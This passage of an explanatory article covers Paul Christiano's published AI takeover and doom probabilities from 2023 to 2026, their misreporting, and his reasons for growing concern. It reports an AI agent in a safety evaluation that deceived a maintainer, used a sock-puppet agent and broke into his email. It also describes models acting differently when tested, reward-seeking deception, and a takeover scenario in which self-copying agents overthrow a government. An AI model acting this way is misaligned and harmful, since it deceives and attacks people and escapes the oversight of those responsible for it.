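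Some alignment researchers were more worried about his independence. One, who had also been affiliated with OpenAI, argued that ties to the company had led safety researchers, including Christiano and himself, to behave with less integrity. He expected Christiano would no longer discuss AI companies honestly. He gave up his membership of Constellation in protest, a research centre whose strategy he thought Christiano had influenced more than anyone else. Another participant replied that Christiano had largely stopped writing in public when he entered government, so he had little public voice left to lose. On this view, some thoughtful people can reasonably work inside powerful institutions while others stay outside and speak freely.

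Christiano partly conceded the point, telling readers that he had softened his writing because he was now a director. His statement was still blunt for someone joining the board of a company's parent. He wrote that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on course to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level, and he gave numerical estimates of that risk. He also said that his joining was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of OpenAI's safety practices in particular, and that outsiders should judge the company by behaviour they could verify.

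The most specific criticism concerned the agreement Christiano signed when he left OpenAI in 2021. It was the company's standard agreement for departing employees and included a promise not to disparage OpenAI. Critics said that it also forbade interference with OpenAI's relations with its staff and investors, and that anyone who revealed it could lose the value of their shares. Christiano had never mentioned the agreement in public, and some took his silence as a sign that he might not speak out if OpenAI's safety oversight failed. The agreement also mattered to his time in government, because an official bound by such a promise might hesitate to publish bad news about the company.

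Christiano confirmed that he had signed the non-disparagement agreement and explained at length why he had not said so before. At least one of the people who had raised the concern found his explanation reasonable. He disputed the critics' reading of what the agreement meant in law and in practice. He also said that he had no OpenAI equity when he joined NIST or in September 2026. If so, the company could not have kept him quiet as an official by threatening to make his shares worthless. OpenAI released most former employees from their non-disparagement terms in May 2024, about a month after his appointment, so any overlap with his government work was probably short. None of this excuses his keeping the agreement to himself for years, and a person on a safety committee may have to disclose things that a company would prefer to keep private.

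## Christiano's published probabilities of takeover and doom

The estimates in Christiano's September 2026 statement seem to be the first he had published since spring 2023. No estimates are known from his time as head of AI safety, and reporters who covered his appointment in April 2024 had only year-old numbers to quote. The best known of these was a 50 percent chance of "doom".

### The podcast remarks of April 2023

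The figure came from *How to Solve AI Alignment with Paul Christiano*, a late April 2023 episode of the cryptocurrency podcast Bankless. According to TechRadar, the hosts had brought up the "doom scenario" of Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk who expects an extremely fast transformation once advanced AI exists. Christiano called his own view a little less extreme and described a more gradual acceleration. He then said the overall chance of doom might be as high as 50-50 shortly after AI systems reach human level.

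In the same interview, he gave a 10 to 20 percent chance of an AI takeover that leaves many or most people dead. This is a much narrower event than doom, which can include bad futures that most people survive.

The press conflated the probabilities of takeover and doom. Fortune (2023) quoted the 50-50 remark straight after a sentence about a "full-blown A.I. takeover scenario", which made the 50% figure look like the chance of a takeover. Business Insider's *Ex-OpenAI researcher says there's a 50% chance AI development could end in 'doom'* (2023) put the larger number in its headline and the smaller one at the top of the story. Both articles appeared on 3 May, after Christiano had published a post that gave a separate probability for each outcome. He said he wrote the post largely because people had misinterpreted some numbers he gave on a podcast.

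### The April 2023 post

Christiano defined an AI takeover as an outcome in which AI systems govern the world and people have failed to build systems that share human values or care much about helping people. He put its probability at 22 percent. Of this, 15 points were for a takeover by systems that people build, before AI makes human intellectual work obsolete. The other 7 points were for a later takeover, in which the AI that people build does not take control but creates smarter AI that does.

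Christiano put the chance that more than half of humanity dies within ten years of AI able to make human labour obsolete at 20 percent. Takeover accounted for 11 percentage points. The other 9 were for causes such as a more destructive war or terrorism, either as a direct result of AI or during the rapid change that follows it.

His highest estimate was a 46 percent chance that humanity irreversibly ruins its future within the same ten years. This is the sum of the 22 points for takeover, the 9 for mass death from other causes, and 15 for other disasters. The other disasters he listed included people driving themselves crazy, a permanent dystopia, and unwise commitments that nobody can undo.

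Adding 22, 20 and 46 gives 88 percent, which would make disaster almost certain. The sum is wrong because the three totals overlap. His figures divide the bad futures into four groups that do not:

| Outcome | Probability | Totals that include it |
|---|---|---|
| Takeover, and most people die within ten years | 11% | 22, 20 and 46 |
| Takeover, and most people survive those ten years | 11% | 22 and 46 |
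| No takeover, but most people die | 9% | 20 and 46 |
| Neither, but the future is ruined in another way | 15% | 46 only |

These four add up to 46 percent, leaving 54 percent for futures without any such disaster. The division is approximate because Christiano set no deadline for takeover, though he thought nearly all the risk fell within the ten years, and because, as he admitted, he treated the death of most people and human extinction as nearly the same.

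By Christiano's estimates, most people would still be alive a decade later in about half of AI takeovers. He reasoned that AI systems might care about humans a little, even if not enough to leave them in charge. He still thought a takeover would be pretty bad on average, because humanity would have given up control of its destiny.

Christiano asked readers not to rely on these estimates. They were his best guesses, and he might say 50 percent one day and 33 or 66 percent the next. He told people to treat the numbers as having "0.5 significant figures", which is too little precision to distinguish 20 percent from 30 percent. Only the 15 percent estimate for takeover by human-built systems had much to do with his work, and he did not recommend deferring even to that.

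All the estimates assumed that people would try to prevent a disaster. In the comments, Christiano estimated that if nobody tried to avoid takeover, the chance of takeover by human-built systems would be about 50 percent instead of 15. He put the chance of eventual takeover at 80 to 90 percent if nobody ever made an effort, provided nothing else went wrong first. He doubted that this scenario was fully coherent, since a company that wants a good product has its own reasons to work on the problem.

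### The estimates of late 2026

In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that there was now a meaningful risk of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term". In a footnote he gave "all-things-considered" estimates of 4 percent over the next year and 15 percent over the next three. He had used that phrase in 2023 for estimates that account for people's efforts at prevention. If the first year passes safely, these estimates imply a risk of about 6 percent in each of the next two.

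Two months later he gave the Hinton Lectures, an annual series in Toronto hosted by the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton. Wells (2026) reports in *Driverless* that Christiano began by saying the risk of an AI takeover within three years was high. By takeover he meant that AI systems would "call the shots" and anyone who tried to stop them, including the US president, would be as powerless as a private citizen trying to stop the US military. He said the chance would be "something like a coin flip" if development went as fast as possible. He hoped governments would intervene to lower it, but thought it would remain exceptionally high even if they did.

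He also told the audience that for most people in the room, the most likely cause of death was an AI accident. Because this compares AI with other single causes, such as heart disease, it can be true even if the chance of dying from AI is well below half. The subheading on Wells's report, "AI will probably kill most of us", is a stronger claim.

In a *Dwarkesh Podcast* interview released on 16 November, Christiano said the risk of takeover over the next year was "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk". He put it significantly above 10% if developers went at full speed without precautions that slowed them much. He also saw about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if development did not slow.

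Some coverage was again unreliable. Dellinger (2026), in *OpenAI Board Member Tells Audience an AI Accident Is the Most Likely*, quoted Buck Shlegeris, who runs the safety group Redwood Research, as putting the chance that AI would leave people dead, enslaved or otherwise unable to live normally within a year at "maybe 20%". Wilkins (2026), in *OpenAI Board Member Warns Public They Could Be "Dead or Enslaved" in One Year*, cited that article but attributed Shlegeris's words to Christiano. Wilkins also shortened the period for the coin flip from three years to "the next year or so".

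| Date | Event | Period | Condition | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2023, podcast | "Doom" | Shortly after human-level AI | None stated | About 50% |
| April 2023, podcast | Takeover with many or most people dead | None stated | None stated | 10–20% |
| April 2023, post | Takeover | No deadline | Realistic prevention | 22% |
| April 2023, post | Takeover by human-built systems | Before AI makes human intellectual work obsolete | Realistic prevention | 15% |
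| April 2023, post | Takeover by later systems that AI builds | No deadline | Realistic prevention | 7% |
| April 2023, post | Most people dead | Ten years from powerful AI | Realistic prevention | 20% (11% through takeover, 9% otherwise) |
| April 2023, post | Irreversibly ruined future | Ten years from powerful AI | Realistic prevention | 46% |
| 2023, comment on the post | Takeover by human-built systems | Before AI makes human intellectual work obsolete | No effort to avoid takeover | About 50% |
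| 2023, comment on the post | Takeover | Indefinite | No effort ever, and nothing else goes wrong | 80–90% |
| September 2026, statement | Catastrophic, irreversible loss of control | One year | All things considered | 4% |
| September 2026, statement | Catastrophic, irreversible loss of control | Three years | All things considered | 15% |
| November 2026, lecture | Takeover | Three years | Fastest possible development | "Something like a coin flip" |
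| November 2026, podcast | Takeover | One year | None stated | Nearer 10% than 1% |
| November 2026, podcast | Takeover | One year | Full speed, without precautions that slow it much | Significantly more than 10% |
| November 2026, podcast | Superintelligence | One year | No slowing | About one in three |

Christiano's two estimates of 15 percent measure different things, so they don't show that his opinion stayed the same. In 2023 he was estimating the probability that human-built systems would ever take over, even decades later. In 2026 he gave the same probability to a loss of control by September 2029. He has published no new figure for takeover without a deadline, but his estimate could hardly be lower than 15 percent now and is presumably a good deal higher.

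The 50 percent estimate in the 2023 comments is more comparable to the coin-flip estimate at the Hinton Lectures. Both are estimates of the chance of takeover in a world that takes little care, though going as fast as possible is not quite the same as making no effort. The earlier estimate had no time limit and the later one covers three years, so they differ mainly in how soon Christiano expects the danger.

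Christiano's 15 percent estimate in September allowed for precautions, while his coin flip two months later assumed that developers race, so the two do not show that the risk more than tripled. His one-year figures are more comparable, because he attached no special condition to either, but they may hardly differ. People usually compare small probabilities by ratio, and since 4 percent is four times 1 percent and 10 percent is two and a half times 4 percent, 4 is nearer to 10 than to 1 by that measure. Christiano probably did become more worried during the autumn, since he told the podcast that these dangers had been on his mind "especially over the last few weeks", but his words do not show a jump from 4 to 10 percent.

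### Why Christiano became more worried

Christiano had long believed that AI would take off fairly gradually and that people would make it safe, according to Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026). Mowshowitz wrote in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (2026) that, apart from the timing, the world Christiano now describes is close to the one he might have outlined in 2016. The two accounts are consistent if Christiano has kept the same view of how things could go wrong but now expects it to happen much sooner.

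The main reason for the new timing is that AI has begun to automate AI research. Once AI systems can do all of that research, each improvement gives a company more and better artificial researchers, which can find the next improvement faster. This loop could stop because new ideas may get harder to find and computing power is limited. In his September statement, Christiano called the evidence very uncertain but thought the loop might be strong enough to overcome both limits. In that case, six months of fully automated research could bring more progress in algorithms than the nearly ten years since the Transformer, the design behind today's language models. He believed the result would be superintelligence. OpenAI had predicted that AI might be able to fully automate the company's research within 18 months, while Christiano's own forecast ranged from several months to several years.

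By November he was pointing to further evidence of rapid progress: hundreds of mathematical results that OpenAI and Anthropic systems had produced in about a month (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*).

Christiano thinks faster progress is dangerous because of how companies train their models. They reward an AI agent for scoring well on its tasks, and an agent that learns to pursue the score, or something that usually accompanies it, may have reason to deceive the people scoring it. RLHF, which he helped develop, has the same weakness, because a system can give answers people like while pursuing aims they would object to. Researchers had discussed this for years as a theoretical possibility, but Christiano wrote that recent incidents had shown it was more than theoretical.

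In Toronto, he described one such incident, which Field (2026) retold in *'Sock puppets'*. During a safety evaluation by the UK institute, a Claude agent posted malicious code on the software-sharing site GitHub to complete a challenge. When the software's maintainer got in its way, the agent hid what it had done, used a second agent posing as an ordinary user to vouch for the request, and broke into the maintainer's email. Nobody had specifically trained it to do these things, but they were useful for finishing the task.

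In *AI accident is most likely reason you will die*, Gibbs (2026) quoted Christiano's judgement that recent months had brought "roughly the things we might expect to see shortly before something really bad". In a later lecture, Christiano said that tests may not give enough warning, because models can detect that they are being tested and adjust their behaviour to what the tester seems to want. This problem applies to the kind of work he had led in government.

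The last part of the argument concerns security at the AI companies. Christiano told the podcast that "extremely unsophisticated actors" had recently got into systems at both OpenAI and Anthropic, with enough access to take most of the companies' work on algorithms. Weak security makes it harder for a company to slow down when its models become dangerous, because a rival or a foreign government with stolen models or methods could carry on, putting the company under pressure to speed up again. Christiano wanted developers to pause improvements to their algorithms straight away while they fixed their security, which he thought would take months, perhaps a year. He admitted that few people shared this view.

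*Timelines are getting crazy short* (Häggström, 2026) summarises the disaster that Christiano described on the podcast. A swarm of AI agents gains control of a company from the inside and copies itself to outside computers. Billions of copies then take over the infrastructure that depends on the internet and overthrow the US government. *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments* (Gibbs, 2026) reports that Christiano added at the lectures that such systems could recruit human allies and sow confusion, so that people in the street could not tell whether they were seeing an AI takeover or a government abusing its power.

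### The dispute over what the numbers are worth

Some people who take AI risk seriously share Timnit Gebru's 2024 complaint about "random numbers". One reader of the 2023 post offered estimates close to Christiano's, including 24 percent for takeover, but said the resemblance mostly showed how uninformative such figures are. Christiano largely agreed, replying that his numbers added little beyond quantifying his basic view that takeover "is a real thing that could happen". In 2026 he again said he had no model that could produce precise or stable estimates.

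Events will not settle the matter quickly either. If a sceptic puts the chance of a takeover within a year at 0.1 percent, against Christiano's 4 percent, a year without one would favour the sceptic by a factor of only 1.04 (99.9 percent divided by 96 percent). Christiano's forecast of superintelligence is easier to test. If development does not slow and no superintelligence appears by November 2027, that would favour a sceptic who had put the chance at 1 percent by a factor of about 1.5.

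Dellinger raised fundraising as a possible motive for some of the researchers who warn about AI, since they work for nonprofits that need donations and urgency helps bring them in, though he thought it might be too cynical to focus only on that. Christiano runs such a nonprofit, but he also sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board, which gives him an interest in sounding calmer. Neither interest shows whether the estimates are right.

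A rough estimate can still be good enough for a decision. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Ege Erdil gave about a 20 percent chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029, while Daniel Kokotajlo put it above 50 percent. They agreed that the difference was not huge and that society needed a plan in either case. Christiano's estimates can be used in a similar way. Few people would accept a 5 percent risk of losing control within three years from any other technology, let alone 30 percent. The imprecision matters more for weighing tradeoffs, such as how long a pause would be justified.

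Other critics think Christiano is too optimistic. In *The Problem*, Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025) set out the research institute MIRI's position that if people build superintelligence with anything like today's understanding, the expected outcome is human extinction. A reader commenting on the 2023 post made a similar case, giving a probability above 95 percent that things go badly if efforts to govern AI fail. Christiano replied that he had very little idea how serious the takeover problem would be. He had not been persuaded by the arguments that takeover was the strong default, and he had as little sympathy for people who were sure the risk was real and hard to fix as for those who were sure it was not.

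He has since moved somewhat closer to his critics' views. In September 2026 he wrote that if people build superintelligence without more robust alignment, he expects them to lose control of it permanently. He still differs from MIRI on the consequences, writing that most people "could die", whereas MIRI expects everyone to die.

His overall estimates are lower than that sentence might suggest because he does not assume that people will build such a system soon, or before they know how to control it. On the podcast he gave a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if nobody slows down, and said it was pretty likely that people would need to slow the process in some way. His higher, conditional figures are the relevant ones for anyone who accepts the rest of his argument but expects the companies to keep racing.
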